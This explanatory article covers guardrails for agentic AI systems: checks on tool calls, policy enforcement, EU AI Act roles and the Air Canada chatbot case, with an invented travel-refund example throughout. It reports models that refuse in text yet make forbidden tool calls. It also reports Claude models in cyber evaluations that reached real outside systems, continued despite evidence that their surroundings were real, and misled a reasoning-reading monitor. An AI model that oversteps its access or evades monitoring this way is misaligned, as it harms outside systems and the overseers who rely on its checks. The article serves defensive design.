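# Guardrails for whole agentic systems: what they cover, how rules vary and how they are enforced

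## From guarding a model to guarding a system

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools. An agentic system is one or more agents together with their tools, memory, data, permissions, users and surrounding software. A guardrail is a check or limit on what the system may read, write or do. It applies while the system is running, whereas training shapes the model beforehand. The earliest guardrails for language models checked text, because text was all the models produced. Agents also issue refunds, change records and send emails, and a check that covers only text can let all of these actions through.

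### How an agent works

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt, plans its next step and produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function with particular arguments. After a tool call, the software runs the function, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats until the model produces a message instead of a tool call, which can take hundreds of rounds for a single request.

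The software that runs the loop is the harness. The model only writes requests, and the harness carries them out, so other software can inspect a request and stop it before the harness executes it. Bolin points out that an agent's output is more than its message to the user. A coding agent's main output is often the code it writes, and the closing message may only be a note that a file is ready.

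IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives a fuller list of parts: the model at the centre, its instructions and memory, planning, tools, the protocols through which agents reach tools and one another, controls (access limits, guardrails and human approvals), and logging. IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, which people tend to confuse. Action-space is the range of things an agent can do, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is its freedom to decide how to proceed. An agent that follows a strict written procedure but can pay out money has little autonomy and still needs careful guarding.

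### An invented travel group

An invented travel group can serve as an example. It has a budget brand and a luxury brand, sells trips in Germany, Singapore and California, and keeps all its accounts in euros. Customers of both brands write to the same customer assistant, an agent that answers ordinary questions itself and delegates refund requests to a second agent, the refund agent. The system has three tools: `look_up_booking` retrieves a booking, `issue_refund` pays money back, and `send_email` sends a message to an address.

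Suppose a customer called Anna Weber wants her money back because the airline cancelled her flight. The assistant passes the request to the refund agent, which calls `look_up_booking`, finds that €240 is due and calls `issue_refund`. The assistant then tells her that the money is on its way. If two Anna Webers have bookings that week and the refund agent picks the wrong booking, the assistant's reply is just as polite, but the €240 goes to the wrong customer.

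A model-level guardrail classifies the prompt and the reply as acceptable or unacceptable. Here both should pass, since the request was legitimate and the reply courteous. The mistake is in one argument of one tool call, which the guardrail never receives.

A refund can also break the rules even when the money reaches the right person. A customer of the invented group cancels the evening before departure and asks for €180 back as a gesture of goodwill. The group's luxury brand allows this, but its budget brand forbids it. The tool call could be identical for both brands apart from the booking number, so whoever checks it has to find out which brand sold the trip and what that brand permits. The wording of the conversation isn't enough to decide whether the refund is allowed.

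### Filters on prompts and replies

Two tools from 2023 show what guardrails originally did. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) presented an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA that acts as a proxy between the user and the model. One check screens the user's message before it reaches the model, and another screens the model's answer before it reaches the user. In the paper's test with gpt-3.5-turbo, the two checks together raised the share of harmful requests blocked from 93% to nearly 99%, but they also blocked 2% of helpful requests.

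Inan, Upasani and colleagues at Meta trained a language model to do the classifying in *Llama Guard* (2023). Given a conversation, it outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe text, the categories that the text violates. The six categories were violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. A developer could swap in other categories by writing them into the classifier's prompt, so the invented travel group could have added one about refunds to strangers. That category would not have helped much, because the classifier would still have received only the conversation.

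A year later, the survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) still defined guardrails as rules that "sit between users and LLMs". *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a proposal for deciding when an agent should ask a person, says classifiers like Llama Guard treat safety "as a property of text in isolation".

A model that refuses a request in words may still carry it out, so its text is not a reliable proxy for its actions. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models of early 2026 a set of mock tools and asked for data that the models should not have accessed. Sometimes a model made the forbidden call even though its final message contained a refusal. Even with explicit safety instructions in the prompt, this happened in 219 runs, about one in twenty. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched requests with and without tools.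 Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available.

Gupta and colleagues named the tools explicitly in their tool-enabled prompts, so the wording changed along with the setting. Cartagena and Teixeira also tested requests that stated only a goal, and in five of their six models naming the tools made no significant difference to the rate of forbidden calls, so wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But both experiments used deliberately harmful requests, so neither experiment's figure is an error rate for ordinary customer service, and most of the models now have successors.

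*RAIL Guard* (2026) offers a partial counterexample. When Anthropic's Claude refused in text, it also tended not to make tool calls, so checking the text worked unusually well for it. Yet 10.6% of the baseline cases involved an unsafe tool call, mostly with no refusal in the text. The invented refund agent also never refused, so a text filter would find nothing to flag.

Another result from Cartagena and Teixeira is perhaps more useful for designing guardrails. When software outside the model blocked the forbidden calls, less personal data reached the models' replies, but the models kept attempting the calls at about the same rate. The test could have missed a drop in attempts smaller than 10 to 13 percentage points.

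### Checks on tool calls, results and delegation

Commercial platforms have recently moved from checking text towards checking actions. Parashar (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, told a customer that content filters could be attached only to a deployed model, not to an agent. Microsoft now documents four places where its Foundry platform can scan an agent's traffic: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The checks on tool calls and tool responses exist only for agents and are still in preview.

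According to Microsoft's documentation, an agent's own guardrail completely replaces the one on its underlying model, so if a developer sets strict limits on the model and looser ones on the agent, the looser ones apply. Most of the risks on Microsoft's list concern content or attacks, such as hate, violence or planted instructions, and scanning a tool call for these would not catch a mistake like a refund to the wrong Anna Weber.

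Delegation creates another gap. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. If the invented travel group attached an input check to its refund agent, that check would never run on requests arriving through the assistant. OpenAI advises developers to put the validation next to the tool that has the side effect, in this case `issue_refund`.

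Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" with checks at each of these places. Anthropic describes a classifier that must approve tool calls, a detector that screens tool results for planted instructions, and further classifiers that run when one agent hands work to another. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans on August 14, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

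Training data for guard models is changing in the same direction. The data for *UniGuard* (2026) includes records of several agents at work, including tool calls and delegation. In some of the unsafe examples, an agent trusts an earlier agent too much. The hypothetical refund agent would make this mistake if it accepted, without checking, the assistant's claim that somebody had verified the customer's identity.

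A gateway is a service between agents and their tools that receives and checks the calls. An enforcement point is where an action waits for a decision, and it can be the gateway, the harness or the tool itself. A policy here is a set of rules with an owner, a scope and a version, and the policy engine is the component that evaluates those rules and returns the decision. In the invented travel group, the gateway would hold the request to pay €240 while the policy engine compared it with the refund policy, and would forward it to the payment system only if the decision was to allow it.

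Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) state in *guardscope* that any control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where it is placed. Even a well-designed refund rule at a gateway has no effect on a payment that takes another route.

### The Anthropic incidents

Safety cannot depend on the model alone or on its environment alone, as four recent incidents show. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests of their hacking skill. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet within reach. The models' behaviour was also a cause. They tended to discount or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, and continued with the task. Anthropic calls these failings biased reasoning and recklessness.

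Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, at first described the events as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By September, Anthropic's researchers had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued when the edits made the real setting clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have inferred so much about the models' beliefs from what the models wrote about those beliefs.

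Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents, which is a strong argument for getting the environment right first. The company still counts infrastructure as one layer among several, because it thinks a model should behave well even when the other layers fail. It also considers the behaviour seen in the incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed the model to attack anything.

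The models in these tests ran without the cyber safeguards of the released products, so Anthropic checked afterwards what its monitors would have done. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. The auto-mode classifiers would have blocked two of the three incidents Anthropic had studied in depth. An offline monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A guardrail can therefore fail because of its inputs as well as its position in the system. In Claude Code, Anthropic prevents this particular failure by giving the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the model's own messages.

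### Coverage, rules and force

Guarding a whole system raises three questions, and a good answer to one does not make up for a bad answer to another. The first is what the guardrails cover, meaning which agents, tools, data and accounts are checked. In the Anthropic incidents, neither the company nor its evaluation partner knew that the internet connection was open, so nobody thought to guard it. Coverage also depends on who is responsible for each part, since the model's developer, the platform and the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use under its own authority) are often different companies.

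Guarding a system also requires knowing which rules apply. The prompts in the Anthropic incidents did not specify which systems were in scope. In the invented travel group, the rules vary with the brand, the country and the task, so no single default would suit every agent. Microsoft's guided set-up for guardrails accordingly begins with questions about an agent's intended users, how it handles data and which tools it has. Rules can also conflict. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Somebody has to decide which agent's rule takes priority, preferably before the conflict affects a customer.

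*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) compares the usual ways of enforcing rules. An instruction in a prompt makes a violation less likely but cannot prevent one. Access control does prevent actions, but it usually ignores what the agent has done before, so an agent allowed to read bookings and send emails could send one customer's itinerary to another. A content filter might find a passport number in that email, but it could not detect that the booking belonged to someone else. In the invented travel group, instructing the refund agent to check the payee therefore does not guarantee that it will. To enforce the check, the group has to hold `issue_refund` until software outside the model has compared the payee with the traveller who asked for the money.

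## Deciding what to cover and who is responsible

In the invented travel group, the refund agent might also have a login for the payment provider's website, or a forgotten call-centre tool might still be able to pay customers. A check on `issue_refund` would miss payments made either way, so the group has to list what its agents can access before it writes rules for them.

### The inventory

*AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company's first compliance task is to make an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The paper's reason is that the legal rules depend on the field in which the agent works, what it does there and whose rights it affects. Most agents share much the same design, but one that ranks job applicants faces far stricter rules than one that summarises meetings.

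For guardrails, the list also needs credentials and outside parties. A credential is the key or account a tool uses to get into another system, and it often permits more than the tool's name suggests. The key behind `issue_refund` might also allow changes to a customer's bank details. A list that starts from the agents will miss the tools that nobody remembers, so it is worth starting this part from the credentials. The group can ask its payment provider for every active key on the account and trace each one to the software that uses it.

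IMDA recommends giving every agent a unique identity that other systems can verify and that is linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A central register should hold each agent's identity and permissions, because companies otherwise lose track of the agents they have created. The records should also show whether an agent was acting independently or for a particular user. For security, IMDA suggests taint tracing, or mapping how untrusted data can move through the system.

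In the invented travel group, the inventory starts with two agents and three tools. The data include names, itineraries, passport numbers, payment records and whatever the agents have stored from earlier conversations. There are three credentials: a database account behind `look_up_booking`, a payment key behind `issue_refund` and a mailbox behind `send_email`. The users are customers and the service staff who take over difficult cases. A mistake can also harm a travelling companion on the same booking who never uses the system, or the other Anna Weber. The outside parties are the model's developer, a cloud platform, the software firm that built the assistant, the payment provider, the email service and the airlines. Airlines are easy to overlook, but their cancellation notices end up in the booking record, where the refund agent reads them. Taint tracing would mark those notices as untrusted,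 along with everything a customer types.

### Ranking the actions

Some entries on this list deserve much more protection than others. IMDA judges risk by both how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. Sensitive data, write access and irreversible actions increase the harm. Autonomy, complicated tasks, exposure to outside content and reliance on someone else's agent increase the likelihood. Version 1.5 of the Singapore framework, which IMDA published in May 2026 and updated in June, includes case studies from companies that have turned factors like these into a procedure.

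Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, replaced its own IT ticketing software with an agent. Before the launch, it scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. It rated about 60% of tickets, such as password resets and access requests, as low in severity and fully reversible. The agent handles these without an engineer. It proposes a solution, the user confirms or objects, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and drafts a fix, but an engineer has to approve it. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and software releases to live systems.

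This account comes from Dayos itself and reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rate, so it is more useful as an example of how to sort than as evidence that the sorting worked. One of the classifications also looks too lenient. If the agent grants somebody access by mistake, Dayos can revoke it but can't undo what that person learned from files they opened in the meantime.

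MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels of agency, taking into account what an agent may do, which data it can reach and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels go through a light review, and those in the middle go through an AI impact assessment. Higher levels require an architecture review and, where appropriate, testing. MSD considers monitoring insufficient for the higher levels of autonomy and will not enable them until its AI gateway can enforce policy while the agents run. It was still building that enforcement when IMDA published the case, so there are no results yet. Building the controls first is still sensible, because agents that are given autonomy earlier could cause harm before the controls are in place.

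MSD's levels help a company decide how much scrutiny a project needs. But one agent can perform both trivial and dangerous actions, so guardrails need a finer ranking, closer to Dayos's. For the invented travel group, ranking by tool is still too coarse, because a €40 refund and a €4,000 refund both go through `issue_refund`.

Suppose that on a busy day the group's agents look up 20,000 bookings and request 600 refunds, 30 of them above €500. If a person needs four minutes to review a refund, reviewing all 600 would take 40 hours, but reviewing only the 30 large ones would take two hours. There would be too many lookups for people to review. Based on these invented figures, the group might rank its actions as follows.

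| Action | Harm if wrong | Can the group undo it? | Can a person review each one? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `look_up_booking` for the verified customer's own trip | Low | Nothing changes | No | Run automatically, audit a sample |
| `look_up_booking` for anybody else's trip | High | No, if the details reach the customer | No | Block |
| `issue_refund` up to €500 | Moderate | Sometimes, if the recipient cooperates | No | Check in code, then run |
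| `issue_refund` above €500 | High | Sometimes, if the recipient cooperates | Yes | Check in code, then hold for a person |
| `send_email` with a fixed text to the address on the booking | Low | No | No | Run automatically |
| `send_email` with any other text or address | Moderate to high | No | Yes, if such emails are rare | Hold for a person |

A €240 refund to the wrong Anna Weber falls below the €500 limit, so no reviewer would see it. Code therefore has to compare the payee with the traveller on every refund. The table also shows why read access isn't automatically safe. `look_up_booking` changes nothing, but an itinerary disclosed to a stranger is harder to take back than a payment. The checks assigned to a person depend on that person being attentive, and IMDA warns that a very low rejection rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping.

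### Who can guard what

Some of the places where software could stop an action belong to other companies. IMDA divides the value chain into model developers, platform providers, tool providers, system providers (the firms that build the agent application), deployers and end users. One company can hold several of these roles. In the invented example, the travel group is the deployer, and the software firm it ordered the assistant from is the system provider.

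The model developer has the most influence on how the model behaves in general but knows the least about the group's business. It can train the model to refuse certain requests. If it also hosts the model, it can screen the prompts and replies that pass through its servers and close the account of a customer who abuses them. But it does not know that the budget brand forbids goodwill refunds, and it cannot tell which of two Anna Webers is writing.

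The cloud platform can scan the traffic that runs through its service for attacks or harmful content, limit the rate of calls and shut an agent down. Tool calls that the harness carries out elsewhere never reach it. Even when a call for €240 does pass through its service, the platform cannot check the amount unless the group supplies the booking and the brand's terms.

The software firm wrote the harness and connected the tools, so it knows how the parts fit together and is in the best position to build an enforcement point in front of `issue_refund`. But it has to learn the refund terms from the group, and after the handover it may no longer see live conversations. It might not find out that a brand has changed its terms until after the agent has applied the old ones.

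A payment provider receives only an amount, a payee and the group's credentials, but that is enough for some strong checks. It can reject a refund larger than the original payment, or one to a card that was never charged, no matter what went wrong inside the agent. It can't judge whether the customer deserves the refund, and it may not know that an agent made the request.

The travel group has the widest view of the business. It knows each brand's terms, can verify customers, decides which permissions the agents receive and can switch the system off. It cannot see how the developer trained the model or why the model chose one booking over another. If the developer updates the model without telling the group, the group may only notice that an agent has started to behave differently.

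Customers see the conversation and, later, their bank statements, but not the checks in between. Still, only Anna Weber knows for certain which trip she meant, so asking her to confirm the flight and date before `issue_refund` runs is an easy way to guard against a mix-up, though not against an impostor.

### Provider and deployer under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, divides the roles differently. Its rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover agents, though agents are not a separate category, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act*. Under the Act's definitions, as reproduced by the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system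 under its own authority, other than for personal purposes.

A company can be both a provider and a deployer. The invented group appears to meet the definition of a provider, although it wrote none of the code, because it had its assistant developed and launched it under its own brands. If it had subscribed to a vendor's finished assistant under the vendor's name, it would only be a deployer. Its role would be harder to classify if it had put its logo on a vendor's ready-made product, because the Act's specific rule on rebranding covers only high-risk systems.

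Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that converse with people have had to design them to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* excludes systems that only exchange messages with other software from this duty. The group's customer assistant therefore needs a notice, but the refund agent, taken by itself, does not. Breaching the transparency rules can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The company remains the deployer if it hires contractors to run the system, provided that they work under its responsibility and control.

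The Act's heavier duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used for recruitment or credit scoring. Nannini and colleagues place customer-service agents that process refunds under the transparency rules and data protection law, and treat them as high-risk only if they feed into credit or insurance decisions. The Commission's draft guidelines support this reading, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*. A system whose intended purpose is not on the Act's list of uses is not high-risk under that list. Adding a human reviewer does not remove a use from the list.

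A deployer can still take on a provider's duties later. The European Commission's *Article 25* has the current wording, under which this happens in three situations:

- A company puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

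According to the Austrian regulator RTR, a substantial modification is a change that was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and that either impairs the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

Suppose the invented luxury brand bought a vendor's assistant, then began to sell holidays on credit and used the assistant to judge which customers could repay. The new purpose would make the system high-risk, and the brand would become its provider. The vendor would no longer be the provider of this system but would have to help the brand. Since an amendment in July 2026, this help expressly includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A vendor can avoid the obligation by clearly specifying in advance that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

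A company that adapts a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. Nannini and colleagues report that the Commission's non-binding threshold is fine-tuning with more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Writing a prompt or connecting a refund tool falls far below that threshold.

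The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot kept its original date, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Much of the interpretation of the Act is also unfinished. The European Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary", and in June 2026 its AI Office was still working on guidelines about responsibilities along the value chain, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE).

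Once the postponed rules apply, deployers of high-risk systems will have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system runs and appoint competent people to oversee it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must also keep the logs they control for at least six months and suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. These duties won't apply to an ordinary refund assistant, but they are still a reasonable minimum for software that pays out money.

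### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company may have to compensate a customer whom its assistant misleads, whatever the company's role under the AI Act. A small Canadian case is one example. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but did not get the money. An airline employee later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

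In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers, who decided the case, read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the website and saw no reason for customers to check one part of a website against another. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

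The decision is a modest precedent. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools. Air Canada also argued its case poorly, relying on contract terms it never submitted and giving the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. No vendor took part, so the decision does not settle how a company and its supplier should share a loss. The chatbot only gave information, whereas an agent might have paid the refund itself.

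Even so, the reasoning matters for guardrails because it depended on whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care. A company that can show which answers it tested, and what it did about the wrong ones, has an argument that Air Canada did not offer. The case also shows that correct information on another page may not protect a company when its assistant gives a wrong answer. If the invented budget brand's assistant promises a goodwill refund that the brand forbids, blocking `issue_refund` stops the payment, but the group still has a customer who relied on the promise. The group's guardrails therefore have to cover what the assistant says about refunds as well as the payments.

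### What buyers and suppliers cannot see

Deployers complain that they have to answer for products they cannot inspect. IMDA accepts that outside agents can be hard to observe, since a buyer may not know what information an agent relies on, what it infers from conversations or how it stores data. A product can also depend on a long chain of suppliers. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes agents that combine several models, data sources and web services from different companies. The company at the end of such a chain may be unable to sign contracts with every supplier because it doesn't know who they all are.

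A supplier may never learn that its web service has become part of a high-risk system because, as Schnurr notes, an agent may connect to the service only while it is running. Broad requests for information take a lot of work to answer, especially for a supplier with many customers, and can expose trade secrets. According to Nannini and colleagues, companies that sell general-purpose agent platforms face a similar problem. Such a company can exclude sensitive uses, both in its contracts and technically, or it can design for the most strictly regulated use it could reasonably foresee. If it does neither, a customer's high-risk use may leave it with obligations it never planned for.

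Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers about information, technical access and other help. Free and open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. Schnurr proposes limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Each supplier would then obtain the information it needs from its own suppliers. A supplier could rule out high-risk use in its terms, but not while marketing its product for that use.

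This is probably more workable than asking one company to sign agreements with everyone upstream. It also favours suppliers, who would owe nothing to users they have no contract with, and Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com were among the companies that gave the project support or input. (Schnurr writes in a personal capacity.) However, it depends on every company in the chain passing information on. Schnurr concedes that Article 25 largely does not address exchanges further up the chain, so a company might still not be told about a known model defect that affects its customers.

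The dispute is narrower for guardrails than for legal compliance. The invented travel group can stop a payment to the wrong person without inspecting the model's weights, and the model's developer doesn't need to know the budget brand's refund terms. But the group needs to hear about new model versions and known failures, or it will test the wrong things. And if the software firm doesn't know that its agent will handle payments, it may never build the enforcement point.

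### Contracts, logs and scoped credentials

A contract can require that exchange of information. IMDA recommends clear terms on security, performance and data protection, and advises companies to reconsider a deployment if the terms leave gaps. The invented group should add notice of model changes, access to logs, an emergency contact and a rule for sharing losses. However, a contract cannot block a payment, and a clause that makes the software firm pay for mistakes may not stop Anna Weber from claiming against the brand that sold her the trip. The group would use that clause afterwards to try to recover the money from the firm.

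The group can use logs to establish what happened. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that issues a refund. The company may later have to explain which model ran, what data the agent used, which policy allowed the payment and who could have stopped it. For the misdirected €240, the log should contain the customer's verified identity, the booking number that the assistant passed on, the booking that the refund agent chose, the payee, the policy version and the decision. The group can then tell whether the assistant, the refund agent or the check failed, and which company has to repair it.

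A scoped credential limits what an agent can do even if everybody has misjudged the model. IMDA recommends that an agent's authority cover only its task, expire after a set time or session, and not pass to other agents. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to grant an agent more authority than they have themselves. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, applies this to its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling for the total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks whatever falls outside it. This is again the company's own description, without test results.

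The invented group could issue a credential that allows one refund of at most €240 on one booking and expires after ten minutes. The refund agent could not then pay €2,400, whatever error it made, and the group would not need to know what caused the error. But if the assistant had already selected the wrong Anna Weber's booking, the credential would authorise the wrong refund. IMDA also acknowledges that current identity systems struggle with permissions that change from task to task and with agents that delegate to other agents, as the group's assistant does.

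Somebody has to look after both the contracts and the credentials. In another IMDA case study, PwC Singapore describes how it divided responsibility for an application that drafts sections of internal reports. A use-case owner remains accountable for its responsible use, other teams advise on risk and build the software, and users review its output. The invented travel group could divide its work in the same way.

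| Task | Who in the group answers for it | Who does the work | What the group needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set refund terms | Each brand's head of customer service | Each brand's service team | Airlines: their cancellation terms |
| Check payee, amount and terms before `issue_refund` | Payments manager | Software firm | Payment provider: details of the original payment |
| Approve refunds above €500 | Payments manager | Trained refund staff | Software firm: a screen with the booking, payee and reason |
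| Restrict recipients and texts in `send_email` | Data protection officer | Software firm | Email service: delivery records |
| Issue and revoke credentials | Head of security | Security team | Payment provider and email service: keys with narrow permissions |
| Approve a new model version | Assistant's product owner | Product team, after testing | Model developer and platform: advance notice and known failures |
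| Tell customers that they are talking to an AI | Assistant's product owner | Software firm | Nothing |
| Keep usable logs | Head of security | Software firm and platform | Both: access for the group at any time |
| Switch the agents off | Duty manager | Duty manager | Platform: an emergency contact |
| Compensate a customer who received wrong information | The brand that sold the trip | Complaints team | Software firm: the relevant logs and any agreed share of the cost |

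No row covers another company's agent. An airline's agent, for example, might one day ask the refund agent for refunds for a whole cancelled flight. By default, MSD keeps agents that come with purchased software from acting outside that software, because the vendors may not have tested them on actions that cross into other systems. The travel group could adopt a similar rule. The airline's agent could send cancellation notices, which the refund agent would treat as unverified, but it could not trigger `issue_refund` until the group had a contract with the airline, a separate credential for the airline's agent and a named employee responsible for the connection.

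## Turning business and legal requirements into rules

Each brand in the invented travel group probably keeps its refund terms in a staff handbook. One rule might read, "If the airline cancels a flight, refund the customer what they are owed. Anything over €500 needs approval." An experienced employee can apply this rule, but software can't until someone specifies who the customer is (the person who paid or the person who travelled), whether the €500 limit applies per payment or per booking, and what counts as proof that the airline cancelled.

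### The parts of a rule

Somebody has to settle these points before anyone writes code, and breaking the sentence into parts helps. For the invented refund sentence, the group might decide as follows.

| Part of the rule | Refunds for cancelled flights |
|---|---|
| Who acts | The refund agent, for a customer who has logged in |
| Which action | `issue_refund` |
| On what | One booking |
| Under which conditions | The booking system shows that the airline cancelled, the amount is no more than the customer is owed and no more than €500 per payment, and the money goes to the customer who asked |
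| With what effect | Allow the payment |
| On whose authority | The brand's refund terms, version 3, owned by its head of customer service |
| What evidence to keep | The request, the facts behind the decision, the rule and its version, the decision and the time |

Researchers who translate policies into code use similar templates. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) uses a language model to fill in the actor, the action, the resource and any condition, and to mark whether the rule permits, requires or forbids the action. The template also distinguishes "must" from "should".

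A rule works without a record of its authority, so that record is easy to leave out. But when a brand changes its terms, somebody has to find the rules that depended on the old ones. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) stores the exact policy sentence inside every rule. When its software blocks a tool call, the agent receives that sentence with the error message and can look for a permitted alternative.

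The evidence should show which version of the rules applied. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) attach to each decision a hash, which is a short code computed from the whole rule set, so that an investigator can establish which rules were in force. They log the names of the facts behind a decision but not their values. Leaving out the values protects personal data, but the travel group would need them to explain why €240 went to the wrong Anna Weber.

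### What code can decide

The refund rule above is a hard rule on one action. Code can check it from a single tool call and a few database fields, and the same inputs always give the same answer.

Other requirements depend on history or data flow. Enforcing "never refund the same booking twice" requires a record of earlier refunds, and enforcing "never email one customer's passport number to another" requires knowing where the number came from. Code can often check these requirements too, but only if it receives that information. *PolicyGuard* (2026) criticises an earlier system for generating checks that had no access to the conversation, so they could not verify whether the agent had followed the required steps.

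A judged rule is one that a model or a person has to interpret, such as "offer a goodwill refund where the circumstances justify it". Laws also contain judged rules, such as the EU AI Act's upcoming duty to suspend a high-risk system that seems to present a risk. Code could suspend the system after ten failed payments in an hour, but a company with nine failures might still have reason to think the system presents a risk.

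In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) found that code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements (74%) in three tests for agents, which covered customer service, in-car assistants and medical records. Simple checks were enough for 88 of them, and the other five needed more elaborate tracking of sequences or data flows. The requirements that code could not enforce concerned tone, made-up information, conversational procedure and common sense.

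A typical company handbook would probably score lower, because the tests Hong and colleagues used had unusually precise policies. They had to select for precision, since 85% of the 80 tests they surveyed stated no verifiable requirements. For the medical test, they had language models write the policy.

IMDA recommends deterministic limits over prompt instructions, especially for riskier actions. If an agent must not use a tool, blocking access is safer than telling it not to use the tool. If the agent must follow fixed steps, the developer can build them into the workflow. System-level limits can also apply equally to all users, while prompt-level safeguards tend to vary between them. IMDA makes an exception for risks that are hard to define with fixed rules, such as harmful content, because a model may handle them better.

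Hong and colleagues' results support this preference. On the customer-service test, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with violations from 52% to 20%. Current models would probably do even better, but a company can't tell from a lower rate whether a forbidden payment can still happen.

Forcing a vague duty into code has drawbacks, though. One policy in the study forbids agents to offer compensation "unless the user explicitly asks for it". Hong and colleagues suggest replacing it with a rule that code can enforce, which blocks the compensation tools until the user's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". They call this rule weaker but more precise. A customer who writes "I'd like something for the night I spent at the airport" has clearly asked, but would get nothing. A German customer would probably write "Entschädigung", which wouldn't match either. The rule also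 covers only the tools, so the agent could still promise compensation in its reply, which is the kind of mistake that cost Air Canada money.

It is often better to split such a duty. The invented luxury brand could cap each goodwill refund at €200 in code and let a model or an employee decide who deserves one. If they misjudge a case, the brand loses at most €200 on that refund.

### A refund rule in Cedar

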